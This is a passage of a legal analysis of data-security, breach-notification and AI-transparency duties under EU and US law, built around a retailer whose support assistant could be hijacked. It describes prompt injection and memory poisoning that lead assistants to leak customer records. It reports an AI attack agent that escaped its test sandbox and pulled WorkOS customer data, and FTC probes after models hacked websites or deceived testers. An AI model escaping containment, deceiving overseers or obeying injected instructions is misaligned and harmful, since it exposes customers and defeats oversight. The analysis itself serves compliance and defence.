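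The main test is in Article 32, which requires controllers and processors to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". They must take into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article's examples of security measures include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular tests of whether the measures work. It covers unauthorised disclosure by any route, which includes prompt injection even though the text doesn't mention it.

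Whether a measure costs too much depends on the risk. Checking every outgoing message by hand would be excessive for a chatbot that answers questions about kettle sizes, but perhaps not for one that handles medical complaints. The state of the art also changes. A filter that removes links from answers might have looked adequate in 2024, but EchoLeak and SalesBleed have since shown how attackers get round such filters. Article 24 requires companies to update their measures where necessary. Breaches of Articles 25 and 32 can bring fines of up to 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles for breaches of the principles in Article 5.

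### What a company has to prove after a breach

In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than 6 million people. Several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about 510 euros, because she feared that criminals would misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

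In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not prove that the agency's security measures were inadequate, because the GDPR is meant to reduce the risk of breaches, not eliminate it. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, so the woman did not have to prove that they were inadequate.

National courts must assess a company's security measures in two stages. They first identify the risks, including their likelihood and severity, and then decide whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. They must examine how the measures worked in practice, not only what the company intended or wrote in its policies. An expert's report may help, but courts can't treat it as always necessary or as sufficient by itself.

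The agency also argued that it wasn't liable because criminals had carried out the attack. The court held that this doesn't automatically excuse a controller, which must prove that it was in no way responsible for the harm, for example because its own failings did not cause it. The Court of Justice also held that fear of misuse can itself be damage that deserves compensation, according to its press release on the case, *Cybercrime* (2023). It left the Bulgarian courts to decide the woman's claim.

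Suppose an email containing injected instructions gets the retailer's assistant to send Marta Lindqvist's order history to a stranger. If Marta sues, the retailer will need evidence from before the leak, such as its analysis of the risks, its reasons for giving each tool its access, and the results of attacks it staged on its own assistant. The vendor's average score on a public benchmark won't prove much, since one assistant can be far weaker than the average. The retailer may lose a case it deserved to win if it ran good tests but kept no record of them.

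### "Reasonable" security in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on data security for private companies. The FTC instead brings cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury to consumers, they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC set out these three conditions in a policy statement, and Congress later wrote them into the Act. A leak through the retailer's assistant would easily meet the second condition, because customers can't see which records the assistant can open.

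A false statement or an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it affects their choices. FTC lawyer Leslie Fair (2019) points out that the agency doesn't have to prove actual injury. If the retailer's website promises that only its own staff read customers' messages, but a vendor's employees can also read them in its logs, the promise may be deceptive even if nothing leaks.

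The leading case on unfair security concerns the hotel company Wyndham. According to Gibson Dunn (2015), the FTC alleged that hackers broke into Wyndham's network three times between 2008 and 2010, leading to more than $10.6 million in fraudulent card charges. The FTC considers a company's security reasonable if it suits the sensitivity and volume of the data, the size and complexity of the business, and the cost of the available tools. Wyndham objected that it had no fair notice of what the law required.

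A federal appeals court ruled against Wyndham in 2015 and described the test as a cost-benefit analysis. Courts should weigh the probability and expected size of the harm at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost consumers, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in Truth on the Market's *Wyndham Decision Highlights FTC Role in Cybersecurity* (2015). National Law Review's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham* reports that Wyndham had notice after the second intrusion at the latest. The court also pointed to earlier FTC complaints against other companies over similar failings, so a company can be expected to learn from other companies' breaches.

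Suppose the retailer's assistant can open 300,000 customers' records, and that stealing them all would cause an average of $20 in harm per customer, or $6 million in total. Restricting the assistant to one customer's orders at a time would cost $15,000 a year in engineering and lost convenience. If the restriction prevents the theft, it is worthwhile when the yearly chance of such a theft exceeds 0.25% ($15,000 divided by $6 million). Nobody can estimate that chance exactly, but a retailer with an unrestricted assistant would struggle to argue that it is below 0.25%.

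Under the GDPR, a security measure's cost to the company is a factor. Under the American test, that cost matters to the extent that consumers bear it through higher prices or worse service. The burden of proof also differs, since the FTC has to show that the retailer's security was unreasonable, while under the GDPR the retailer has to show that it was appropriate.

### California's audits, risk assessments and damages

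California adds more specific duties. Under regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026, some businesses must complete a yearly cybersecurity audit. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the audit requirement applies to businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also applies to businesses with yearly revenue above $25 million, adjusted for inflation, that process the data of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive data of at least 50,000 consumers.

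If the retailer has revenue of $60 million and data on 300,000 Californians, it will need an audit. Its own employees may carry it out if they are independent of the security team. The audit report must describe gaps that put personal information at greater risk, and the retailer must keep the relevant documents for at least five years. A senior executive must certify to the state's privacy agency that the audit is complete. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, the first certificates are due by 1 April 2028 for businesses with revenue above $100 million, 1 April 2029 for those between $50 million and $100 million (including the retailer), and 1 April 2030 for smaller ones.

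Businesses must carry out a risk assessment before they sell or share personal information, process sensitive information, or use automated technology for significant decisions such as those about jobs or loans. Some AI training also requires one, including training for profiling. The assessment weighs the benefits of the processing against the harm to people's privacy, and it must describe the purpose more specifically than "improving our services". A system that answers questions about deliveries wouldn't normally need an assessment, but one that analyses customers' reports of burns might, because health information is sensitive. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026 and continues.

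Californians can also sue over some breaches without proving a financial loss. Under section 1798.150 of the state's Civil Code, a business that fails to maintain reasonable security may owe each person whose unencrypted data is stolen between $107 and $799 per incident, or the actual loss if that is higher. For 100,000 customers, the total would be between $10.7 million and $79.9 million. The section covers only certain data, such as an email address with its password, or a name with a social security number or medical information, so a stolen list of names and orders would not qualify. The GDPR requires actual damage and guarantees no minimum sum, but it covers any personal data, and a well-founded fear of misuse may count as damage.

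### The AI Act's cybersecurity duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in naming attacks on AI models. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to change how they behave. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but an injected instruction is an outsider's attempt to change a system's output.

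These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but they and the Act's other high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The retailer's support assistant will probably never fall under Article 15, because answering product questions is not a high-risk use, but a tool that ranks its job applicants will. The provider must design such a tool to meet Article 15, and the retailer, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use and monitor how the tool performs. Applicants' data is still protected during the delay, because Article 32 of the GDPR already applies to it.

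### Is it negligent to give an assistant access to customer records?

A critic of the retailer could argue that any company that gives an assistant access to customer records is negligent, because prompt injection is a known risk and no defence against it is complete. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable company would take.

It is hard to dispute that the risk is known, because EchoLeak became public in June 2025 and model developers now publish how often such attacks succeed. Even if the retailer has never suffered such an attack, the Wyndham ruling suggests that a court may expect it to have learned from others' experience.

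Whether a defence is complete depends on what it is meant to prevent. Nobody can guarantee that a model won't follow a stranger's instructions. But if the assistant's database tool can return only one customer's orders, no instruction can make it return everyone's. The critic has shown that an assistant can be hijacked, but this doesn't prove that an attacker could use it to steal customers' data en masse.

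The critic's conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that it is negligent to run a known risk that nobody can eliminate. The strongest reply is that this would make nearly every business negligent. Criminals have been tricking support staff with false emails for decades, and no training stops all of them, yet hardly anyone thinks a shop is negligent merely because its staff can look up orders. Neither the GDPR nor Section 5 requires perfect security, so the law supports the reply to that extent.

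The critic can answer that C-340/21 requires measures intended to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible", and that the retailer could have avoided this breach by not connecting the assistant. Those words support the critic when read alone, but the same judgment lets companies consider cost, so it can't require them to give up every useful service that carries some risk.

A better answer is that an assistant differs from a clerk. A clerk who receives a hundred strange emails will probably tell a colleague, and can open only so many records in a day, whereas an assistant may process a thousand such emails overnight. If each had a 0.2% chance of success, as in the best benchmark result quoted earlier, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The retailer also chose to add this risk when it could have kept the clerk.

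That supports a narrower argument, although the general one still fails. A company is negligent if it knows that a hijacked assistant could expose many customers and could greatly reduce that danger at a modest cost, but doesn't. For the retailer, the most important fact would be how many records the assistant can reach in one exchange, followed by whether it can send them to any address or only to the one stored in the customer's account. A court would also consider how sensitive the records are, whether the retailer had tested its assistant by attacking it, whether anyone would have noticed a thousand unusual emails, and how much a narrower design would have cost and reduced service.

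The retailer would probably lose with the original design, which let the assistant search every account and reply to whoever wrote in. The redesigned version should be defensible even if an attacker hijacked the model, provided the software limits worked and the retailer can prove it. If the thief used a stolen database password, the assistant's design would be irrelevant because it didn't cause the loss.

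### Dividing responsibility between the retailer and its vendors

If the retailer rents the model from one company and buys the support software connecting it to the customer database from another, both vendors will usually be processors. Article 32 requires processors to secure the data they handle, so the retailer isn't solely responsible. But Article 28 requires the retailer to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and the retailer can't transfer its own duties by contract.

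If the retailer and a vendor are both responsible for the same damage, Marta can claim all of it from either, and whoever pays can recover a share from the other. A processor is liable only if it has broken its own duties under the GDPR or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. The table shows how these rules might apply to several failures.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it | Contract term that would help |
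|---|---|---|
| The database tool could open every customer's record | The retailer, or the software vendor if it supplied the tool that way | Narrow access by default, with a list of all permissions |
| The support software's link filter missed an outgoing address | The software vendor | Prompt warning of flaws and a deadline for repairs |
| The model followed an injected instruction | The model vendor in part, though none can promise prevention | Test results for the exact model and interface, and notice before either changes |
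| A thief copied old chats from a vendor's logs | The vendor that kept them | Short storage periods, no training on chats, proof of deletion |

Under Article 28, the contract must require the processor to act only on documented instructions, get permission before passing data to a subcontractor, help with customers' requests, delete or return the data at the end, and allow audits. The article has no requirements specific to models, so a retailer that wants test results or notice of a new model version has to ask for them. A small retailer may not get them from a large vendor, and may also have to accept a low cap on what the vendor will pay. That cap binds only the two companies, so Marta can still claim the full amount. Limits in the retailer's own software will therefore probably protect it better than anything it can negotiate.

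A vendor can be directly responsible in the United States too, but the FTC has become more cautious about blaming developers for what other people do with their products. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate large numbers of false reviews. Christopher Mufarrige (2026), who directs the agency's consumer protection bureau, explains in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that any particular customer would use the tool to break the law. He also objects to condemning a technology because someone could misuse it. On that view, a model vendor would not be liable merely because a stranger can hijack its model.

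Companies can also face FTC complaints over false claims about their products. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98.3% accurate, although in the company's own tests it was right only 53.2% of the time on non-academic writing. A vendor could face a similar complaint if it advertises that its filter stops 99% of prompt injections but the filter achieves that rate only on the attacks it was trained on.

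### Orders and settlements in the United States

In 2023, the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, used videos to train algorithms without consent, and failed to stop hackers from taking over cameras. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

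The FTC's case against Illuminate Education, which stores student records for American schools, did not involve AI, but the same failings would be equally serious in a company that uses it. The FTC alleged that a hacker obtained the data of 10.1 million students, including some health information, almost two years after a vendor had warned Illuminate about its network. The hacker had unrestricted access for 13 days. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the complaint, Illuminate had kept students' information unencrypted until January 2022 and failed to remove inactive accounts.

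The final order requires Illuminate to run a security programme, publish a schedule for deleting data, and delete whatever data it doesn't need. National Law Review's *When "We Take Security Seriously" Isn't Enough* (2026) dates the order to 5 June 2026. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but state authorities can often demand money. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* reports that California, Connecticut and New York obtained $5.1 million over the same breach.

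In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company access to nearly 3 million users' photos, along with location data, despite promising not to share data in this way, and had set no contractual limits on their use. No hacker was involved, and sharing the data would have broken OkCupid's promise even with contractual limits. The recipient, the AI company Clarifai, says it has deleted the photos and the facial-recognition models it trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The settlement bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data.

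Earlier that month, Mufarrige had argued that privacy is often a secondary consideration for buyers, so promises about it may be less likely to be material. The OkCupid case shows that the FTC will still enforce such a promise when it considers the violation clear enough. A retailer shouldn't count on customers' indifference to privacy as a defence.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

In March 2023 ChatGPT had a data breach, and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It lifted the ban in April but kept investigating. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the breach to it, had not established a legal basis before training its models, had not adequately informed people and had no system to check users'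 ages. It also penalised OpenAI for not running an earlier information campaign. It did not charge OpenAI with inadequate security under Article 32.

A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. It annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, weeks after the Garante opened its formal proceedings. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision, it should then have passed the case to Ireland, even though the alleged violations predated the recognition.

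The court decided only that the wrong authority had acted. It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules on training, transparency or breach reports, so other companies can't cite the judgment as approval of what OpenAI did. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) goes too far when it describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the fine. The judgment does make it easier for a company from outside the EU to change its regulator during an investigation, by setting up a subsidiary in another member state before the regulator issues its decision.

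### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). They followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so customer data was not the main reason for the inquiry.

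On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic has warned investors the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The demands are not accusations, and the FTC may never bring a case. But the documents it has requested would let its lawyers compare what the companies promised customers about security with what they knew from their own incidents and tests. Deception cases normally begin with this kind of comparison.

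## When a leak must be reported

The duty to report a leak is separate from the duty to prevent one, because whether a company loses data depends on luck as well as security. European and American law differ widely on reporting. For example, if a thief copies the retailer's list of names and orders, the retailer may have to tell an EU regulator within three days without having to tell anyone in California.

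### What counts as a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) sorts breaches by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a hijacked assistant changes Marta Lindqvist's delivery address, that is an integrity breach even though nobody copied anything. Guessing from support emails which customers are expecting a baby may be unlawful, but it isn't a reportable breach, because there was no security failure.

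Every US state has its own breach law, and the customer's state of residence generally determines which one applies. These laws usually cover only certain kinds of data. Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code lists the kinds it covers and requires notice if an unauthorised person has acquired such data unencrypted, or if the company reasonably believes so. The list is much like the one for California's damages claims, and it doesn't include order histories. New York has a similar list, but its law can require notice after unauthorised access alone, even if nobody copied the data.

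### Deadlines and thresholds

| | GDPR | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the authorities | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 15 days of telling customers, if more than 500 residents are affected | Whenever the company has to tell residents |
| Telling the people affected | Without undue delay, if a high risk to them is likely | Within 30 days of discovery | Within 30 days of discovery |

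A company becomes "aware" under the GDPR when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The EDPB allows a short investigation first, but a company can't postpone the deadline by declining to investigate. If a vendor acting as the retailer's processor discovers the breach, it must tell the retailer without undue delay, and the retailer's 72-hour reporting deadline normally starts when it learns of the breach.

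The first report to the regulator can be incomplete, and the company can add details later. The report should estimate how many people and records are affected, describe the likely consequences and the company's response, and give a contact. There is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. California instead lets a company delay its notices to customers while it determines the scope of the breach.

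A retailer with its main office in Ireland reports a cross-border breach to the Irish regulator. An American retailer with no establishment in the EU must report to the regulator of every member state where affected customers live, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them. It must normally contact customers directly, in a message that covers only the breach. A blog post or press release alone isn't enough.

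The GDPR also requires a record of every breach, including those too minor to report. Failing to report a breach carries the same maximum fine as inadequate security under Article 32, and a regulator can penalise the two separately.

### Five cases

In each case below, the affected customers live in the EU, California and New York. The reasons follow the table.

| What happened | GDPR | California and New York |
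|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent sends 2,000 customers' records to a stranger | Tell the regulator and the customers | Tell only customers whose records contain listed data |
| A researcher demonstrates the same flaw on invented customers | No report, but check whether anyone used it earlier | No notice |
| The model gives a stranger Marta's unlisted phone number | Tell the regulator if the number came from the retailer's data | No notice |
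| An employee pastes a customer file into a personal chatbot account | Tell the regulator unless the file is almost harmless | No notice for an order file, probably notice for social security numbers |
| Logs can't show whether data left | Tell the regulator if there are signs of an attack | No notice without reason to believe that someone obtained listed data |

The disclosure was unauthorised because the stranger who received the records had no permission to read them, even though the hijacked agent did. The recipient is hostile and could use the order numbers to write convincing emails about refunds, which makes this leak more serious than one the EDPB considers ordinarily unlikely to cause substantial damage, such as a leaked name and address. Some records also mention burns, and the EDPB considers harm likely when health data leaks. The retailer should therefore tell all 2,000 customers.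 In California, only the customers who described an injury might be entitled to a notice, so the retailer would have to read the stolen messages to find out whom to contact.

The researcher's demonstration used invented customers, so it exposed no personal data and is not a breach. But the flaw existed before the researcher found it, so the retailer has to check whether anyone else found it. If there is no sign that anyone did, the retailer should record the flaw and its reasons for not reporting it. The flaw may still violate the retailer's duty to keep data secure. If the researcher had opened even one real customer's record, that would be unauthorised access under the GDPR, even if the researcher meant well.

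When a model outputs a phone number, the retailer must first determine where the number came from. An invented number is an accuracy problem rather than a leak, and a number that was already public creates little new risk. But if the model learned Marta's number from support emails, its answer is personal data, even under the Hamburg authority's view that the model itself contains none. The security duty covers accidental disclosure, so a regulator would probably not accept the argument that no security failed because the model worked normally.

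The EDPB's closest example is a bank customer who receives somebody else's statement. The bank investigates briefly, checks whether other customers could be affected, and reports the breach. A model that has memorised one customer's number may have memorised others, so the retailer should report its leak too. It doesn't have to tell Marta unless the risk to her is high, as it would be if she were hiding from a violent former partner. American law doesn't require notice because a name and phone number aren't among the types of data that trigger it.

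The employee who pastes a customer file into a chatbot was allowed to open the file but not to share it with the chatbot's operator. If the retailer had approved the tool and signed a contract with the operator, there would be no breach. The EDPB also lets a company consider whether the data went to a recipient it trusts, such as a regular supplier that will delete the data on request. If the employee used a personal account, the retailer has no such relationship with the operator, so it should normally report the breach. If the file contains social security numbers, California's exception for employees who acquire data in good faith probably won't help, because it doesn't cover further unauthorised disclosure. New York excuses some inadvertent disclosures if misuse is unlikely and the company documents its reasoning, but an employee who pastes a file on purpose may not qualify.

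The last case depends on what else the retailer knows. Suppose it finds an email with hidden instructions and can see that the assistant queried the database soon after reading it, but has no record of what the assistant sent. In Europe, it should report the incident, because it must be able to justify any decision that a risk is unlikely, and it can correct the report later. If it knows only that a flaw existed, it may not need to report. In California, by contrast, the retailer must notify customers only if it reasonably believes that somebody acquired their data, and a missing log gives it no reason to believe so.

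### The change proposed in the Digital Omnibus

Under the Commission's proposal, companies would have to report a breach to the regulator only if it was likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. According to Rijo, they would file through a single EU reporting point, which would also take reports required under other laws on security incidents. Until it opens, companies would still report to the national regulators (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The proposal is not law, so the 72-hour rule still applies.

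The proposal's higher threshold matters more than its extra day. The recited phone number and a pasted list of ordinary orders would probably no longer require a report. That would spare regulators many minor cases but also remove a check on companies' judgment. Today, a regulator that hears of a breach can disagree with the company's assessment and order it to tell the people affected. Under the proposal, a company that wrongly rated a risk as moderate would tell neither its customers nor the regulator that could correct the mistake.

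### WorkOS, from first access to explanation

WorkOS sells software that other companies use to manage logins. In October 2026 an AI agent got into an internal tool that combined data from its sales and customer support systems. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 October | The agent first accesses the tool's programming interface |
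| 30 October | The agent retrieves records in bulk; an employee then notices unusually heavy use of a connected system, and WorkOS removes public access to the tool |
| 30–31 October | WorkOS secures the tool's login and replaces or revokes credentials for connected services |
| 2 November | WorkOS publishes its first account and begins to notify customers |
| 3–5 November | A security researcher comes forward with evidence and says the data has been deleted |
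| 6 November | WorkOS explains the cause |

The exposed data included names, email addresses, phone numbers, job titles, account histories, product use, and excerpts from sales calls and support conversations. The agent could reach the tool from the internet and log in with a predictable credential meant for software development. Nothing limited how fast it could request records.

If the GDPR applied, a regulator would probably count the 72 hours for reporting from 30 October, when WorkOS traced the queries to the tool, so the deadline would have been 2 November. The five days before anyone noticed the agent would not count, but slow detection can be evidence of inadequate security. American state laws probably required no notice for most of this data, since business contact details aren't usually among the types of data that trigger it.

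WorkOS's first account, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), did not mention the access on 25 October or the email addresses of its customers' users. The later bulletin added that a limited number of support messages contained such addresses. Suppose the retailer were a WorkOS customer and received a general notice on 2 November. It would have known that its employees' contact details might have leaked, but perhaps not that its shoppers' email addresses had too. The retailer would be the controller of the shoppers' data and would have to decide for itself whether to report the leak.

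The researcher had been running security tests with ARTEX, a framework for AI agents that carry out attacks, when the agent escaped its test environment. An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, which is good evidence of who was responsible. WorkOS says the researcher assured it that the data was deleted, but this is harder to verify. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) notes that the claim of an accidental escape also comes from the researcher, and that WorkOS has not said how many customers were affected. The explanation makes misuse less likely, but a breach still occurred. A stranger who promises to delete data is also not the kind of trusted recipient the EDPB describes.

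### Why AI incidents are hard to scope

WorkOS had its own logs, as well as timestamps and request details from the person behind the agent. A retailer that rents its assistant may have neither. If the vendor runs the assistant's tools, a request that sends customer data to an attacker leaves from the vendor's servers, so the retailer's network logs show only its normal connection to the vendor.

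The conversation may be missing because the vendor never logged it or has already deleted it. If the hidden instruction was on a web page, the attacker may have changed the page since. Running the same request again doesn't prove what happened, because a model can respond differently the second time. The database log may still list the orders the assistant looked up, but most of those lookups will have been for genuine customers. Heavy use exposed the agent at WorkOS, but a hijacked assistant that takes 200 records over a week might not stand out.

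Matsuoka notes that a poisoned model, a malicious entry in an agent's memory, a compromised plug-in and a single prompt injection can all leave the same record of tool use, although investigators need different evidence to identify each. The cause can greatly change the number of people affected. If the assistant handles 400 emails a day and one injected email misled it once, the leak may be limited to one exchange. If the attacker planted a false entry in its shared memory 30 days ago, the retailer has 12,000 exchanges to check. The retailer can give a range in its first report, but it can't notify the right customers until it knows the cause.

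A retailer may never learn of a flaw in a hosted service, because the vendor can repair it without any action by the retailer. With software on its own computers, the retailer has to install the repair and so learns that something was wrong. Article 33 requires a processor to report breaches to its clients, but a flaw that nobody is known to have used may not count as one. In one EDPB example, a hosting company finds an error that lets any user open any other user's account. It must tell the affected clients, who then have to establish whether they suffered a breach. But a vendor that finds no misuse may conclude that no client was affected, even if its logs are too incomplete to show misuse. The retailer then has no reason to investigate, and Marta never learns that a stranger could have read her messages.

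## What consumers must be told, and when they can refuse

A breach notice reaches Marta Lindqvist after something has gone wrong, but companies also have to tell her some things in advance: that an AI is answering her, what happens to her data, and that an AI made a picture or text she is looking at. A company can do one of these well and fail at the others. For example, its privacy policy might name the vendor that keeps her chats, while the company never tells her that she is chatting with an AI.

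| What Marta should learn | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| An AI is answering her | Article 50(1) of the AI Act | Some state laws, with different triggers |
| What happens to her data | Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR | Notice at collection under the CCPA, and other state laws |
| An AI made this content | Article 50(2) and (4) of the AI Act | A few state laws, mostly on images, audio and video |

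Article 50 requires that Marta be told she is dealing with an AI, but it doesn't entitle her to a human instead. If the retailer offers no other channel, she can only end the chat. Her legal rights to refuse mostly concern her data.

### Dealing with an AI

*Article 50*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires a provider to design a system that interacts directly with people so that they learn it is an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the retailer is the provider of its assistant because it built the chatbot for its own use and launched it under its own name. If it had bought a finished chatbot and only connected it, the vendor would owe the duty.

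The duty covers email as well as chat. It doesn't apply when an employee uses an AI tool to draft a reply, reads the draft properly and sends it. The Commission warns companies not to rely on the possibility of human review, so the duty would probably still apply if a retailer's employee sent hundreds of drafts without reading them.

A single prominent notice that the assistant is AI, shown before the first exchange, is usually enough, partly because people stop noticing messages they see constantly ("banner blindness" in the guidelines). However, the Commission lists complaints handling among the riskier settings where reminders are likely to be necessary, so the opening notice may be enough for a question about a delivery date but not for a long dispute over a cracked kettle. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, nor is calling the software an "assistant" or stating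 generally that services on the website use AI. The assistant must also disclose that it is AI whenever a customer asks. If it writes to a courier's employee to arrange a collection, it should add that it acts for the retailer.

The exception for obvious cases is narrow. The guidelines' example, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, is an internal assistant for staff trained to use AI. A retailer's customers have had no such training, and some are children or elderly, so the retailer shouldn't rely on a robot icon to make its use of AI obvious.

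The guidelines don't bind courts. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted. Article 50 itself has applied since 2 August 2026.

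American state laws are narrower and differ from each other. California's 2019 bot law prohibits using an online bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable under that law. An assistant called Emma that answers questions about returns might not break the law even if customers think Emma is a person. Maine's 2025 law is closer to the European rule because it requires a notice when a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human. In Utah, most businesses must disclose that they are using AI only if the consumer clearly asks. New York and California have stricter rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, but California's rules exclude bots used only for customer service.

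### Content made by AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of a generative system to put a machine-readable mark in its output, so that software can detect it. The deployer must visibly label deepfakes, and also text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* requires a label that people can perceive without special tools.

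The definition of a deepfake covers images that resemble existing objects or places, as well as people, and would falsely appear authentic. A photorealistic generated image of the retailer's kettle in a real kitchen could therefore need a label. Consumer safety is a matter of public interest, unlike an ordinary product description. If the retailer publishes an AI-written warning that a kettle may cause burns, it must label the text unless a competent person has reviewed the substance, not just the spelling, and someone holds editorial responsibility.

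A separate duty covers emotion recognition. If the retailer's phone system infers from customers' voices that they are angry, the retailer must tell them the system is operating. Article 50 doesn't require the retailer to explain why it uses the system, but the GDPR does, because the voice recording is personal data.

In the United States, California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to mark images, video and audio, but not text. New York requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. A retailer that sells in both states may therefore have to disclose that the model in a product advertisement is synthetic, but neither law requires a label on AI-written text in the same advertisement.

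### What the July amendment postponed

The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed much of the AI Act but not the chatbot notice.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026, including for older systems |
| Labelling deepfakes and public-interest text; notice of emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 |
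| Machine-readable marks, for systems on the market before that date | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The grace period for marking has therefore just ended. According to the law firm Cooley, the bans on certain practices and the duties of general-purpose model developers also stayed on their earlier schedules. The amendment added bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

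Some high-risk systems may remain exempt after the postponed duties begin. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. This test applies to the type and model, so one unit lawfully sold before the duties begin can exempt later identical units. If a vendor launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and never redesigns it, a private employer could use it for years without those duties applying. The GDPR has no such exemption, and the amended Act leaves the GDPR almost unchanged.

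National authorities will handle most enforcement of Article 50, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office is responsible mainly where one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine.

### What happens to Marta's data

When the retailer collects data from Marta, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell her who is responsible for the data, why the retailer uses it and on what legal basis, who receives it, how long it is kept, and what rights she has. The notice must list the AI vendor, or at least its category, among the recipients. For automated decisions with significant effects, the notice must also explain the logic involved.

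If Marta asks the retailer to send the replacement to her sister, Article 14 applies because the retailer didn't get the sister's address from the sister herself. The retailer must also tell the sister where it got her data. It has at most a month to inform her, or until its first message to her if it uses the address to contact her. A link in the delivery message would normally be enough. Article 14 excuses a company if informing people would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB wants regulators to apply that exception strictly when AI developers collect data from the web.

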